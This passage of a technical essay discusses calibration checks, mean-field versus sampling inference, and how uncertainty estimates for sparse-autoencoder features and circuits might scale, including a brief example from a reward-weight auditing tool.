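Simulation-based calibration tests the inference on simulated data, where the true latent values are known. The analyst draws latent variables from the prior, simulates data from them, runs the approximate inference and records where each true value falls in its approximate posterior. If the inference is right, the true value falls in the lowest tenth of the posterior 10% of the time, and likewise for every other tenth. Too many true values at both ends mean that the approximate posteriors are too narrow.

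In the two-cause example, where the mean-field variance is $1/2$ instead of $2/3$, nominal 95% intervals would contain the truth about 91% of the time. Yao and colleagues propose a weaker version of the check that tests for bias in the estimate by looking only at whether the results are symmetric. Mean-field passes it here because its means are right.

A full calibration check detects dropped explanations, such as those that caused the earlier gap between 99.9% confidence and 76% accuracy for two overlapping features. Running it on a trained dictionary would take little compute, since it requires only simulated activations and no retraining.

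Calibration checks are limited because they simulate data from the same model that inference assumes. An SAE's prior treats features as independent, so the simulated features would be independent too, and inference could be perfectly calibrated on them but wrong on real activations. Simulating from a richer model, such as SynthSAEBench with its correlated features, would make the test harder, but it would still rely on a guess about what real features are like.

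An analyst can also compare mean-field with exact or Monte Carlo inference on a small case. Twenty on/off features have about a million combinations, few enough to list, but larger cases require sampling. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) compares sampling with mean-field in simulated regressions with many predictors. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard sampler, took 7 to 30 times as long as mean-field, but the mean squared error of mean-field predictions was 3% to 90% higher, and in some cases more than 100 times higher.

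Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can't handle on/off variables directly. Gibbs sampling can, by updating one variable at a time given the others, but it rarely switches between rival explanations. To switch from the first overlapping feature to the second, it has to pass through "neither" or "both", which happens about once in 1,500 sweeps. A short run would stay with one feature and appear to confirm the mean-field answer.

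None of these comparisons tests the latent-variable model itself, because exact inference with a wrong dictionary still gives a posterior over the wrong features. To test the model, an analyst has to check its predictions against new activations, or intervene on a feature and see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

### Can these methods scale to a learned dictionary?

The largest BeFOND dictionary has 524,288 latents, which form about 137 billion pairs. Storing a four-byte correlation for each pair would take about 550 gigabytes per token. But most features are clearly off on any given token. If 50 remain plausible, they form only 1,225 pairs. If at most five of the 50 can be on together, there are about 2.4 million possible combinations, so even exact inference is practical.

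Selecting the candidates is the difficult part. An analyst who took the features with the highest mean-field probabilities would again leave out the dropped explanation. A safer list would also include features whose directions overlap strongly with those of the apparently active features. It would then include the second of the two nearly coinciding features, even if its mean-field probability were 0.00001.

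Some methods avoid the pairs. With 100 single effects, the sum-of-single-effects model would store about 52 million probabilities per token, and one cycle would take roughly as much compute as 100 passes of an ordinary encoder. That is too slow for billions of tokens but reasonable for the few that an audit depends on.

Linear response also takes less computation than it appears to. For BeFOND's model, the matrix to invert is a diagonal matrix plus $\Phi^\top\Phi/\sigma^2$, where the columns of $\Phi$ are the feature directions. A standard identity reduces this to inverting a matrix with one row and column per activation dimension, which is 2,304 by 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B. The benchmark version of BeFOND counts the same evidence repeatedly, so the correction would need the version with a fixed prior. Even with that version, the correction would be reliable only for weakly coupled features.

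Estimating uncertainty about the dictionary takes much more compute. Bagging would require training perhaps 30 dictionaries and matching their features, since each run can order or split them differently.

The error is easiest to correct when the latent variables are goals. The Alignment Auditor infers at most a few thousand reward weights, and its posterior has a single peak because both the normal prior and the Bradley–Terry likelihood have concave logarithms. With 2,048 weights there are about 2.1 million correlations, which a full-covariance approximation or linear response could handle easily. In the example where honesty and approval always coincide, either method would show that the data had not reduced the uncertainty about the difference between the two rewards.

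### Uncertainty estimates for features and circuits

As of December 2026, no published method appears to give a joint posterior or credible sets for SAE features. BeFOND and Baker and Li's variational SAE both use a factorised posterior. Random draws disrupted the choice of active features in the variational SAE, so Baker and Li suggest either adding the randomness to the decision about which features are active or using a prior that gives positive probability to a feature strength of exactly zero.

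One of their measurements shows why such estimates would be useful. In an ordinary TopK SAE that kept 256 features, the median gap between the weakest feature kept and the strongest one rejected was 0.0001, after the activations were normalised. The SAE's output includes the first as active and sets the second to zero, without indicating how close they were.

Researchers have done more work on circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a discovered circuit as an estimate that depends on the sample of inputs, and notes that researchers seldom report its uncertainty. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. The paper proposes a method that guarantees the circuit's stability under such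 changes. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) offers certificates for SAEs, but they cover whether a language model running on the SAE's reconstructions can substitute for the original, not whether a particular feature is active.

Circuits built from SAE features are also much larger than a list of 50 candidates. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), between 10,700 and 31,100 features per example had a non-zero score for their effect on the output. At the upper end, the features form about 484 million pairs, too many for anyone to inspect, though a computer can store them.

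A stable result also does not show that the alternatives were explored. If two features are equally good and a fixed starting point always leads the algorithm to the same one, the result will be perfectly stable even though the other feature never appears.
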